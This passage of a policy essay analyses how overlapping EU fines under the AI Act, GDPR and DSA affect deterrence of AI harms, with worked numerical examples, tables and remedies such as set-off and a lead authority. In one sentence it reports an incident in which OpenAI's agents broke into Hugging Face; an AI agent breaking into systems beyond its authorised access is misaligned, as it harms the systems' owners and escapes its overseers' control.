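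The usual rule of dividing the harm by the chance of paying would lead to the same mistake. For two rounds of tests, it gives a fine of €2 million (€600,000 divided by 30%), twice the largest fine that leads to the right choice. Calfee and Craswell show that a fixed fine should depend on how quickly the harm and the chance of punishment fall as the firm takes more care. If the fine varies with the harm, the best fine can be smaller than the harm, even though some offenders escape. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, later concluded that the best fixed fine can be higher or lower than the usual rule gives.

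A larger total fine can also drive the company out of the market. If the tool earns €900,000 before tests and fines, the company withdraws it once the total fine exceeds €3 million, because it would then expect a loss even with three rounds of tests. Employers might have valued the tool at far more than the harm it caused.

Baker and Raskolnikov suggest in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that this loss of profit may matter more than the change in precautions. When the law becomes less certain, a firm may change its precautions only slightly, yet lose much more from the greater risk of punishment. They think this helps explain why large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules if those rules are clear.

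Uncertainty can also lead to too little care, even with high fines. Suppose the authorities' decisions are so erratic that the chance of a fine is 30% after one round of tests, 25% after two and 23% after three. The company would run a second round only if the fine were above €4 million, but it would leave the market once the fine reached about €2.3 million, so no fine would make it choose two rounds. Stigler (1974) similarly argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then protects people less.

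In *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, Block and Sidak argue that exorbitant but very rarely imposed penalties are not the best way to deter price-fixing, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake efficient conduct for collusion.

As one solution, Calfee and Craswell examine charging a firm only for the harm that adequate precautions would have prevented. A firm that narrowly misses the standard then pays very little, so firms have no reason to go far beyond the standard. Some firms still escape punishment, but dividing the charge by the chance of punishment corrects for that. EU authorities already have to consider the gravity of a breach, so they can move in this direction by imposing small fines for slight breaches.

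### Which AI duties are unclear?

The AI Act's high-risk duties are unclear partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were not ready in time. A deeper problem, according to Graux and colleagues, is that the Act applies the methods of product safety law to human rights. A laboratory can test whether a toy breaks when a child pulls it, but it is much harder to agree on a test for when a gap between men's and women's scores becomes unfair.

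It can also be unclear which company has a duty. Braun and colleagues give the example of a firm that uses a general-purpose AI system and may take on the provider's duties, depending on what it does with the system. They also report that official translations of the DSA differ, with Article 42(2) referring to very large online platforms in English and French but to very large online search engines in German.

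Taking more care doesn't help a company when two authorities want opposite things. The AI Act allows providers to use sensitive data to correct bias only when strictly necessary. If the hiring-software company tests its tool on real disability data, a data protection authority may decide that synthetic data would have been enough. If the company uses synthetic data and misses a bias, the market surveillance authority may fine it for poor testing. *Streamlining the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), commissioned by the technology industry group DOT Europe, uses this rule as an example of two regulators supervising one activity. It expected Germany's Federal Network Agency to apply the AI Act and the country's data protection authorities to apply the GDPR.

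In such a conflict, higher fines could lead the company to stop selling the tool without making it any clearer which test to run. Joint guidance from the two authorities would help more than changing the fines.

By contrast, some breaches are easy to recognize. A company that collects applicants' health records without looking for a legal basis can't blame a missing technical standard. High total fines for that breach are unlikely to make a careful company overspend on compliance.

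### Authorities that ignore each other's fines

Suppose three authorities investigate the same AI failure, and one thinks the right penalty is €60 million, another €80 million and the third €100 million. If each imposes its own figure, the firm pays €240 million, far more than any of them thought right. If each instead adds only enough to bring the total up to its own figure, the firm pays €100 million, whatever order they act in.

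Adding the fines is still correct if each authority fines the firm for a different harm. A leak of health records and an injury from the same medical chatbot are separate losses, and a top-up rule would let the firm pay for only the larger one. The €240 million is excessive only to the extent that the authorities counted the same harm more than once.

Stigler argues that an enforcement agency doesn't fully take into account the costs it imposes on the firms it regulates, and that it tends to justify its budget by its activity. His example is a US Federal Trade Commission report on the labelling of furs and textiles. The agency had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases, but had no measure of whether this was too much enforcement or too little. A regulator that judges itself by the fines it imposes has a similar reason not to reduce them to account for other regulators' fines.

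Rose's *The Multienforcer Approach to Securities Fraud Deterrence* examines an American system in which a federal agency, state regulators and private class-action plaintiffs can all pursue the same fraud. Rose accepts that several enforcers could in theory produce the right level of deterrence, but concludes that they probably don't, and doubts that more data would settle the question.

### The American policy against "piling on"

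The US Department of Justice's *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings* has included a policy against duplicate corporate penalties since May 2018. When several parts of the department pursue one company for the same misconduct, their lawyers should consider what the company pays to each and aim for a fair total. They should also try to consider, where appropriate, penalties from other American and foreign authorities. The policy allows extra payments to compensate victims.

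In *Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein Delivers Remarks to the New York City*, Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, compared duplicate penalties to "piling on" in American football, when players jump on an opponent who is already down. He warned that repeated punishments might exceed what was needed to repair the harm and deter future violations, and could hurt innocent employees, customers and investors.

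Under the American policy, prosecutors consider what the company will pay in other settlements as well as what it has already paid, so they can divide one total penalty between several authorities. EU rules mostly require the later authority to take account of an earlier fine, which leaves the first authority free to fine the company for the whole failure.

However, a company can't enforce the American policy in court, whereas it can rely on Article 50 of the EU Charter. Rosenstein also acknowledged practical obstacles, including the timing of other cases and limits on sharing information across borders. The department reserved the right to impose a full penalty on a company that had sought leniency from another authority by disclosing only some of the facts.

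*Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties in Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory* (Galeotti, 2025) sets stricter conditions for the department's Criminal Division. A company must ask for coordination well before it settles with the other authority, and it should normally pay that authority within a year of settling with the division. Prosecutors should generally not give credit if this would take money from victims and the other authority has no effective way to compensate them.

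### When a worse breach costs no more

Penalties should also give a firm that has committed a small breach a reason not to commit a larger one. Economists call this marginal deterrence. In Stigler's example, a thief who loses a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

Stacking can weaken this incentive, because the number of laws a firm breaches doesn't show how serious its conduct was. Suppose a very large social network with €20 billion of turnover uses AI to decide who sees job advertisements, and skips the risk assessments that the AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA require. Its maximum fines are 3%, 2% and 6% of turnover, or €2.2 billion in total. Now suppose an employer with the same turnover deliberately uses banned software to infer its workers' emotions, without a legal basis for processing their data. Its maximum fines are 7% under the AI Act and 4% under the GDPR, again €2.2 billion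 in total.

Authorities have to consider how serious an infringement is, and fines such as Meta's have stayed far below the ceilings. An authority can therefore punish the deliberate breach much more heavily than the missing assessments. The equal ceilings would become a real problem if fines regularly approached them.

Stacking may have a stronger effect on whether a firm tells the truth. Misleading the Commission in a DSA investigation could cost the social network up to 1% of turnover, or €200 million. If its image generator lacks safeguards, an honest answer could expose it to fines of up to €1.2 billion under the DSA, or €3.4 billion in total if the AI Act and the GDPR also apply. The additional laws therefore give the firm more reason to hide the failure. One authority can offer a lower fine in return for cooperation, but it can't promise that the other two will do the same.

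### Duplicate paperwork is not a duplicate fine

Much of the industry's case concerns compliance costs rather than penalties. DOT Europe surveyed its member companies about the main problems. In the resulting report, it complains that the GDPR, the AI Act and the DSA require overlapping risk assessments, and that one security incident can require several reports with different forms and deadlines. The companies know their own costs but have an interest in lighter rules, and their answers can't show whether the rules cost more than the harm they prevent.

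Graux and colleagues make a similar complaint in their study for the European Parliament. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment and the GDPR's impact assessment often apply to the same system, but differ in scope, procedure and supervision. Graux and colleagues consider many of the duties reasonable on their own, but find that the combined burden may fall more heavily on small European firms than on multinationals, which can absorb it more easily.

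If a second assessment costs €150,000 and repeats the first, every firm pays for it, including those whose products are harmless. Removing it saves money without making applicants less safe. A second fine of €1 million with a 5% chance of being imposed adds €50,000 to the expected cost of breaking the rules, but nothing to the cost of following them if the duty is clear. Removing that fine would therefore make a breach cheaper without saving compliant firms any money.

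The two problems still overlap, because a duplicate duty gives authorities another breach to punish. Braun and colleagues propose a "once-only" rule, under which an assessment or report for one law could also count for another with the same purpose. A firm would then do the work once, and if it failed to, authorities could more easily treat the failure as one omission instead of two. Braun and colleagues don't see deregulation as the answer, because they think the problem is how the laws fit together rather than the protection each one offers.

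When two regulators investigate, a firm that has done nothing wrong may still have to pay lawyers and answer two sets of questions. Stigler argues that the state should, in principle, repay the defence costs of people it charges and then acquits. DOT Europe instead wants regulators to coordinate so that several of them don't investigate the same practice. This would save innocent firms money, but fewer authorities would be looking for breaches.

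### What would the proposed remedies change?

The table shows how four remedies would change the expected total of fines and damages for the image generator from the previous section. Ideally, this total would equal the €100 million of harm. The network buys the worthwhile filters once the total exceeds €66.7 million, and the wasteful human checks once it exceeds €267 million. The middle column uses the original fines of €100 million, €80 million and €100 million. In the last column, each authority charges for the whole harm, so the fines are €500 million, €333 million and €500 million. Both columns include €15 million of expected damages and assume that the three cases succeed or fail independently and that the network has a turnover of €20 billion.

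| Remedy | Expected total with the original fines | Expected total if each authority charges for the whole harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | €79 million | €315 million |
| Full set-off | €66 million | €259 million |
| One ceiling of 7% of turnover for all laws | €79 million | €315 million |
| A lead authority that imposes one fine | €45 million | €115 million |
| Authorities share leads but don't coordinate amounts | €170 million | €751 million |

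#### Mandatory set-off

Full set-off reduces each later fine by whatever the firm has already paid, so the firm pays only as much as the largest fine. It lowers the total less than one might expect, because it has no effect when only one case succeeds. It would be just enough to stop the network from buying the wasteful checks under the excessive fines, but under the original fines it would narrowly lead the network to decide against the useful filters. The second result holds only if the network has to pay after any failure, even when it has complied with all three laws.

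A set-off rule also has to account for appeals. bpost's competition fine was reduced to reflect its postal fine, and the reduction remained after a court annulled the postal fine. An authority may also be reluctant to spend years on a case if set-off will reduce its fine to almost nothing, and fewer investigations would further lower the total penalty a company can expect.

#### One ceiling for all laws

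A common ceiling would extend the GDPR's limit on linked breaches to the other laws. It would change nothing in the table, because even the excessive fines total €1.33 billion, less than 7% of the network's turnover. It would matter mainly in extreme cases, where a large harm or a low chance of detection may justify a very high fine. Once a firm had reached the ceiling, a further breach would not increase its total fine.

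The choice of ceiling would matter more for small firms. If the AI Act's rule for small firms applied to every law, a company with €5 million of turnover could be fined at most €350,000 for selling its users' health records. The current ceiling under the GDPR is €20 million.

#### A lead authority

Having one lead authority would avoid penalising the same harm several times. The table assumes that this authority has a 30% chance of success and imposes the largest fine that any one authority would have chosen, which is €100 million in the middle column and €333 million in the last. The €100 million fine is too low because the network no longer faces the other two cases. The lead authority would have to impose about €283 million to bring the expected total to €100 million.

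This arrangement depends heavily on one regulator. If it is slow, short of staff or too close to the industry, no other authority can make up for it. Delays have already built up under the GDPR's one-stop-shop. Making the AI Office the lead would raise another concern, because Graux and colleagues question its independence within the Commission and whether it can do its existing job without dedicated resources.

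#### The Digital Clearinghouse 2.0

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has proposed a forum for all the authorities that enforce EU digital laws. An earlier version, the Digital Clearinghouse, met seven times between 2017 and 2020. *Key elements of the EDPS concept note ‘Towards a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0’* (Wiewiórowski, 2026) proposes that the new forum have a permanent secretariat, publish information about its work and give all members an equal say. Authorities would join only the discussions that concern them.

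The forum could help authorities agree on what unclear duties mean, which would address a cause of over-deterrence without lowering any fine. Wiewiórowski also wants them to share information about open cases, but warns that they often lack the legal power to do so. Giving them that power would probably require a new law, which the EDPS's *Digital Clearinghouse 2.0* describes as "not yet on the cards". Wiewiórowski suggests that, in the longer term, the EU could reduce the number of regulators for closely related laws and create an independent central body.

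Sharing leads could also increase over-deterrence, as the last row of the table shows, unless the authorities also agreed on the size of the fines. Better coordination would help them meet one of the Court of Justice's conditions for a second punishment. A forum for coordination could therefore make duplicate fines easier to defend in court, even though firms might welcome it as protection against them.

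## When do stacked penalties deter too little?

Stacked penalties deter too little when authorities rarely impose them, when authorities can't collect them, or when a firm's assets are worth far less than the harm it could cause. Each extra law gives another authority the chance to act, but it doesn't make a fine easier to collect or give a small firm more money to lose.

### Fines far below the ceilings

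The largest fines imposed under the EU's digital laws are a small fraction of the maximum those laws allow. The shares in the table are approximate and are based on the whole group's turnover in the year before the fine.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of turnover | Highest ceiling for a first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Meta, €1.2 billion (2023) | 1.1% | 4% |
| DSA | AliExpress, €550 million (2026) | 0.4% | 6% |
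| DMA | Google, €890 million (2026) | 0.25% | 10% |
| AI Act | None known | | 7% |

The Irish authority fined Meta for sending personal data to the United States, and this was still the largest GDPR fine in early 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *GDPR Enforcement Holds Firm as Data Breach Notifications Surge Across Europe*. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shopping platform AliExpress left unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics online for weeks after someone had flagged them, and that its recommender system promoted illegal products. Google's total combines two fines, one for favouring its own services in search results and one for stopping app developers from pointing users to cheaper offers.

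As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone under the AI Act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The ceilings don't explain why DMA fines are so low. Competition law has the same 10% ceiling, yet in 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, more than 4% of the group's turnover, over its Android phone software. DMA fines may be lower partly because gatekeepers have had to comply with the DMA only since March 2024, whereas the Android breach had lasted for years.

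Most GDPR fines are much smaller than these. The national figures in the EDPB's annual report (2026) add up to 2,161 fines worth €1.16 billion in 2025. Ireland's four fines and France's 84 made up 88% of that amount. The rest averaged about €69,000, but that average includes 542 Slovak fines of less than €900 each, so it is a poor guide to what a large AI company would pay. The French total may also include fines under other privacy rules, according to a warning about French data from DLA Piper (2026), a law firm that surveys GDPR fines.

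Fines in AI cases have usually been in the millions of euros or less. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) describes a €5 million Italian fine on the developer of a virtual companion that failed to check users' ages. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial firm nearly €500,000 for letting algorithms reject credit card applications without human oversight or a proper explanation. The hiring tool does something similar.

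A fine far below the ceiling can still be large enough to deter. If the Hamburg firm's rejections caused €200,000 of harm and the firm had a 40% chance of paying, a €500,000 fine was exactly right. If the chance was only 10%, the fine should have been €2 million.

For a large group, the ceilings on fines are high enough to offset a low chance of being fined, unless the harm is very large. The network with the image generator faces three maximum fines totalling €3.4 billion. If each had only a 3% chance of being imposed, the expected fines would still be about €100 million, enough to match €100 million of harm. If the harm were €5 billion, the maximum fines would be too low even if all three were certain.

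### Few investigators and long delays

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Other units also work on enforcement, but evaluating the most capable models requires specialists, and the Office has to supervise many AI systems built on those models as well.

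The Office may depend heavily on companies to report their own failures. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report that quotes him (高, 2026), also describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A good tip from an employee could raise the chance of detection more than several extra inspectors would.

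Many national authorities were slow to start. The deadline for countries to tell the Commission which body would be their contact point for AI market surveillance was August 2025, but only eight EU countries had done so by March 2026. The national authorities will decide most cases about hiring tools that a company builds on someone else's model.

A low chance of being fined can cancel the deterrent effect of a large stack of penalties. In the image generator example, halving the chance of each fine would lower the expected total from €79 million to €47 million. The network would then skip the €4 million filters if it had to pay after every failure, whether or not it had the filters. If buying the filters protected it from fines, it would still buy them, but they would save it €4.1 million, only slightly more than they cost.

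The GDPR's record suggests national enforcement can stay weak for years. In *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou (2025) blames the law's reliance on national authorities for inconsistent decisions, inefficient enforcement and limited deterrence. Zhou expects similar problems under the AI Act, but thinks central enforcement by the AI Office may work better for general-purpose models.

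Companies often challenge decisions in court for years. At the end of 2025, Meta and TikTok were still challenging European Data Protection Board decisions from 2022 and 2023, including the one that led to the €1.2 billion fine. The Court of Justice did not rule until February 2026 on whether WhatsApp could challenge a 2021 decision at all.

A fine costs a firm less the later it is paid, unless the authority adds interest. For a firm that earns 10% a year on its money, paying €100 million in five years is equivalent to paying about €62 million today. A manager who expects to leave within three years may ignore that fine.

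Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram may be an example of weak deterrence. Meta identified the risk in its first four annual DSA reports for the two platforms, yet the European Commission preliminarily found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged. If the Commission confirms this finding, the threat of a 6% fine was not enough to make Meta fix a problem it knew about.

Courts also cancel or reduce fines. DLA Piper notes that firms have appealed successfully in most countries, so the published totals overstate what they end up paying. A Rome court reportedly annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI had called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the relevant period. If other developers now think a similar fine has a 50% chance of surviving an appeal, it deters them no more than a €7.5 million fine that was sure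 to stand.

Some appeals achieve much less. According to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026), the EU courts cut Google's Android fine by only 5%, to €4.125 billion. The case ended in July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision.

In September 2026, the EDPB adopted guidelines with a strong presumption that authorities should fine any deliberate or negligent GDPR breach that is not minor, and put them out for consultation until 13 November. The guidelines could make authorities more willing to fine the firms they investigate, but won't help them discover more breaches.

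### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition service from billions of photos it copied from websites and social media. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because Clearview had not obeyed the French order. Because Clearview had no office in the EU, the GDPR's one-stop-shop did not apply, and each authority could act on its own.

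These penalties add up to €95.7 million, but there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of them. The company says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU.

Stacking adds little deterrence in such a case, because the same obstacle affects every fine. If each authority has a 2% chance of collecting, the expected cost of the full €95.7 million is only €1.9 million. The AI Act has since banned untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, so Clearview could face another fine in the Act's highest tier, but that fine would be just as hard to collect.

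Authorities can still act against customers within their reach. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview. Such fines can help keep a product out of the European market, but they don't remove Europeans' faces from Clearview's database.

Most large AI developers have offices, customers and income in the EU, which makes them much easier to pursue than Clearview. The Clearview case is a better guide to what might happen if a developer outside the EU releases a harmful model for anyone to download.

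### When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

A company can't lose more than it has. Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*. If *L* is the total a firm would owe after a failure and *A* is the value of its assets, the firm loses whichever is smaller. This smaller amount replaces *E* in the condition for buying a precaution:

(*r*₀ − *r*₁) × min(*L*, *A*) > *c*

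Suppose a developer with €500 million of assets sells an AI agent that helps run electricity grids. Each year, the agent has a 1% chance of causing a blackout with €10 billion of harm. Constant monitoring would cost €20 million a year and halve the risk. The monitoring would prevent €50 million of expected harm a year, so society should want it.

For the developer, however, monitoring is worth only €2.5 million a year, because it lowers the risk of losing €500 million by half a percentage point. The developer therefore doesn't buy it. Monitoring would pay for itself only if the developer had more than €4 billion of assets.

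More fines would not change this decision. If the developer owes victims €10 billion, their claims already exceed its €500 million in assets. A €30 million fine under the AI Act and a €40 million fine under the GDPR would raise the total claims to €10.07 billion, but the developer would still lose €500 million. The fines could even leave less for the victims if authorities took a share of those assets. Some countries avoid this, including Germany, where an insolvent company's fines are paid only after its ordinary creditors.

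Shavell showed that a firm that can't pay for the harm it might cause not only takes too few precautions but also does too much of the risky activity, because its prices don't cover the full risk. It also has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for the blackout would cost at least €100 million a year (1% of €10 billion), while going without cover costs the developer only €5 million a year on average. Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive requires AI providers to buy liability insurance.

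The problem is milder if careful firms owe nothing. Monitoring would then spare the developer the whole 1% risk of having to pay. The developer would therefore buy the monitoring if it had more than €2 billion of assets, but still wouldn't if it had only €500 million.

Large groups can pay for far more harm, but a group can put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets. The *ILVA* ruling can raise the subsidiary's GDPR fine, but it doesn't by itself make the parent pay that fine or the victims' damages.

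A firm can be unable to pay for harm much smaller than a catastrophe. In 2025, for example, a US judge approved a settlement that gave people whose faces were in Clearview's database a 23% stake in the company, because it could not afford a suitable cash payment.

Stacked fines can still help if authorities impose them before anything goes wrong. Suppose the grid developer has €1 billion of turnover, and an authority can fine it up to €30 million under the AI Act for lacking monitoring. The authority would need a 67% chance of catching the developer each year to make spending €20 million on monitoring worthwhile. If the GDPR also required the monitoring, to keep customers' data secure, a second fine of up to €20 million would lower the necessary chance to 40%. The developer could afford both fines. An authority could also order it to stop selling the agent until the monitoring was in place,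 which would work even if the developer couldn't pay a fine.

### How a small fine can block a large one

The rule against double punishment can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a data protection authority fines the social network €2 million for launching its image generator without an impact assessment. The AI Office is preparing a €200 million fine, which has a 40% chance of success. The network accepts the smaller fine, and the decision becomes final.

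If the facts are the same, the AI Office must now justify a second punishment. Suppose this halves its chance of success, from 40% to 20%. The expected cost of its fine then falls from €80 million to €40 million, so the network saves an expected €40 million by paying €2 million. The network should accept the small fine even if it is certain it would win an appeal.

The network can't rely on this tactic. It doesn't choose which authority acts first, and the Volkswagen case shows only that accepting one fine can endanger another, not that it always will. If the AI Office coordinated with the data protection authority and based its case on the missing filters instead of the missing assessment, its fine would be much safer. Accepting the small fine could also give victims evidence for damages claims.

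Authorities have little guidance on how to divide a case. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the courts have not yet discussed how the DSA overlaps with other EU law.

The proceedings against Temu may test whether dividing a case works within one law. In October 2026, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the poor risk assessment that led to its €200 million fine, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). A month later, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had also failed to reduce the risk of illegal products, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. If the first fine becomes final, Temu could argue that both decisions punish the same failure. The Commission can answer that assessing a risk and reducing it are separate duties, and that Temu could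 have done one without the other.

### Waiting for another authority

An authority may leave a case alone because it expects another authority to take it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants somebody to act but would rather somebody else did.

Suppose an authority would spend up to €2 million of its budget to stop a breach, and a case costs €1 million. If it is the only authority, it always acts. If there are two such authorities that can't communicate, and each is content for the other to act, the model predicts that each acts half the time, so neither acts in 25% of cases. With three authorities, the chance that nobody acts rises to 35%, because each relies more on the others.

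In practice, authorities can consult each other, and *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* requires some of them to do so. Consultation lets an authority find out whether anyone has taken the case, but it also gives it a defensible reason to wait for someone else's decision, which may take years. Waiting seems less likely after a public scandal such as the Grok images than after a complaint about an obscure hiring tool, which creates much less pressure to act.

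### Overlap as insurance against a passive regulator

De Hert and Hajduk (2024), in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence*, argue that enforcement can work well without a strict division of tasks, because several authorities can protect the same public interest and support each other's work. If one regulator is too weak, too cautious or too close to an industry, another may still act. De Hert and Hajduk accept that this requires a proper EU framework for cooperation, which the GDPR does not provide.

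Meta's advertising case shows how useful it can be for more than one regulator to review a decision. Zhou recounts that Ireland's authority at first accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising. The authority changed course, and Meta was fined €390 million, only after authorities in other countries objected and the European Data Protection Board overruled it. All of these regulators were applying the GDPR, so overlap can help even without a second law or a second fine.

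The value of this insurance depends on whether the authorities fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three authorities ignores half of all breaches. If their failures are independent, all three ignore only 12.5% of breaches. Now suppose that in 40% of cases a shared problem, such as a budget cut or political pressure, stops all three. If each still ignores half of all breaches, adding the second and third authorities reduces the share of ignored breaches only from 50% to about 40%.

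Some EU authorities do share such problems. One government may fund both the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority. A country that was late to set up its AI supervision may also have neglected its privacy regulator. The Commission enforces several of the laws under the same political leadership, so a trade dispute with the United States could make it more cautious about enforcing all of them.

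Having one authority enforce both laws makes coordination easier but removes some of the protection against a regulator failing to act. Financier Worldwide reports that the European Data Protection Board encouraged countries to put data protection authorities in charge of certain high-risk AI systems. Such an authority could see the whole case and set a sensible total penalty, but if it did nothing, neither law would be enforced.

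Even separate authorities can become less willing to challenge each other. In 2025, the European Data Protection Board issued no binding decisions to settle disputes between national authorities. The Board presents this as progress in building consensus, and it may be right. But if the authorities that once objected to Ireland's lenient approach have stopped objecting, the lack of binding decisions would be a bad sign for deterrence.

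## What do penalties do to spending on safety?

A higher expected penalty doesn't necessarily make AI safer, because reducing the risk is only one way for a firm to lower what it expects to pay. The firm can also produce documents that make it look compliant, hide the evidence, or delay or withdraw the product.

Suppose the hiring-software company's tool has a 10% chance of a serious failure. After a failure, the company has a 30% chance of paying €20 million in fines, so its expected penalty is €600,000. The table shows the company's net gain from each of three responses.

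| Response | Cost | Effect | Net gain if fines total €20 million | Net gain if fines total €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the tool on better data | €200,000 | Chance of failure falls to 4% | €160,000 | €1.6 million |
| Commission an impressive risk assessment and file it away | €50,000 | Chance of paying falls to 20% | €150,000 | €950,000 |
| Stop recording how disabled applicants score | €20,000 | Chance of paying falls to 15% | €280,000 | €1.48 million |

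Only retraining the tool helps applicants. A company that chose just one response would hide the evidence if the fines were €20 million, but retrain the tool if they were above €60 million. Larger stacked fines can therefore improve safety, but hiding failures would still be worthwhile. Even after retraining the tool, the company could save €600,000 at the higher fines by spending €20,000 on hiding its failures. Removing that incentive requires a separate penalty for concealment.

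High fines can also drive out honest companies and leave those that hide their failures. If the tool earns €1 million before these costs, an honest company that retrains it would lose €400,000 on average at the higher fines, because its expected costs are €1.4 million. It therefore withdraws the tool. A company that retrains the tool and also hides its failures has expected costs of only €820,000, so it still makes €180,000 on average and keeps the tool on the market.

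Writing a risk assessment may reveal a bias that nobody had noticed, but the document does little for applicants if nobody acts on it. A firm's total compliance budget is therefore a poor measure of safety, because it includes spending on both retraining and unread assessments.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Testing and logging can make an AI system safer, but they also create evidence that authorities and victims can use against the firm. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) discusses this kind of problem, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines which penalties would solve it.

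Firms can spend on preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder or less profitable, and on policing measures, which make it more likely that someone will detect and punish it. A locked cabinet is preventive, whereas monitoring, investigating and reporting are policing. If a firm has to pay for every wrong that comes to light, policing saves it money by deterring some wrongs but costs it money by exposing the rest.

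For the very large social network, monitoring what people make with its image generator might cost €1 million and cut the risk of a serious failure from 10% to 6%. If a failure causes €100 million of harm, monitoring prevents €4 million of expected harm. But the records it creates also raise the chance that the network has to pay after a failure from 20% to 40%. The table shows the network's expected fines plus the cost of any monitoring.

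| Total fines after a failure | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| €250 million for any firm | €5 million | €7 million |
| €500 million for any firm | €10 million | €13 million |
| €250 million for a firm that monitors, €500 million for one that doesn't | €10 million | €7 million |

Doubling the fines makes monitoring less attractive, because monitoring raises the chance of paying faster than it lowers the chance of failure. Monitoring becomes attractive when the difference between the two fines is large enough. Arlen and Kraakman recommend a scheme like the one in the last row, with high penalties and reductions for firms that police themselves. A firm that does everything required should still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection, here €250 million. Otherwise, the price of its service wouldn't reflect the harm it still causes.

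A duty to monitor also makes a firm's promise to investigate failures more believable. Managers may make that promise sincerely before launch, but employees can foresee that an investigation afterwards would mostly produce evidence against the company. If skipping the investigation is itself punishable, managers have more reason to keep the promise.

Fines based on harm work better for preventive measures that an authority can't easily judge from outside. A bonus for launching early may encourage engineers to skip safety tests, but a regulator would struggle to write a rule against every such bonus. A firm that expects fines for the resulting failures has a reason to change the bonus.

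EU law already contains part of this solution. Providers of high-risk AI must build automatic logging into their systems, and missing logs can count against them in a product liability case. If authorities checked half of all firms for the monitoring in the example, a €4 million fine for not having it would cancel the €2 million advantage. It is harder to make a company search its logs for problems it would rather not find.

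Arlen and Kraakman mainly discuss deliberate wrongdoing by employees, whereas many AI failures are accidents. They say their conclusions also apply, with some changes, to unintentional harm. Arlen (2012) argues in *Corporate Criminal Liability* that deterring corporate crime generally requires penalties for both the company and the individuals responsible. Fines under the EU's digital laws fall mostly on companies.

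### Reporting one incident to two authorities

A firm that reports its own failure creates particularly useful evidence. Suppose hackers steal applicants' health data from the hiring-software company in 2028. While investigating the theft, the company discovers that its tool marks down disabled applicants.

The GDPR gives the company 72 hours to report the theft. Article 73 of the AI Act normally gives it up to 15 days to report a serious incident, which can include a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The market surveillance authority must then pass any report of such a breach to the national bodies that protect those rights, so one report may reach several authorities.

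Suppose the company could face a €6 million fine under the GDPR and a €4 million fine under the AI Act. If it doesn't report the theft, it has a 20% chance of paying each fine, for a total expected cost of €2 million. If it does, the data protection authority is certain to act, and the chance of the AI Act fine rises to 80%.

| What the company does | GDPR fine | AI Act fine, at an 80% chance | Expected cost |
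|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, without leniency | €6 million | €4 million | €9.2 million |
| Reports, and the data protection authority waives its fine | None | €4 million | €3.2 million |
| Reports, and both authorities cut their fines to €1 million | €1 million | €1 million | €1.8 million |

Here, reporting costs less than staying silent only if both authorities reduce their fines or the second can't use the report. Otherwise, even a full waiver from one authority isn't enough. The fine reductions would have to be larger if the report also helped victims to sue.

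Both the GDPR and the AI Act let authorities consider whether a firm reported its own breach, but neither guarantees a set reduction in the fine. In their 2017 guidelines on fines, the EU's data protection authorities said that merely making a report the GDPR requires is not a mitigating factor.

The alternative to leniency is to punish companies for staying silent. Without leniency, silence saves the company €7.2 million, so if it had a 20% chance of being caught, the extra fine would have to be €36 million to cancel out that saving. The GDPR caps the fine for failing to report a data breach at €10 million for a company with less than €500 million of turnover. The "once-only" reporting that Braun and colleagues propose would reduce the company's paperwork, but without shared leniency it could make filing a report riskier.

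### What Tsoy's model predicts

In a 2026 model of AI safety investment, Tsoy traces how penalties reach a developer through the firms that use its language model. One example is travel agencies whose chatbot might offer customers unqualified legal advice. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each agency. The agencies can add safety training of their own before deciding how much to sell.

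In the main version, only the agencies pay for accidents, through fines or lost reputation. More safety data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the one before. If the agencies do some of the training themselves, the total amount of safety training behind each chatbot, *k*, is:

*k* = (*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Here *b* is the part of an agency's costs that safety training can reduce, *A* is how strongly its profit depends on its costs, *λ* is the price of a unit of safety data, and *β* is how quickly accidents fall as the amount of data grows.

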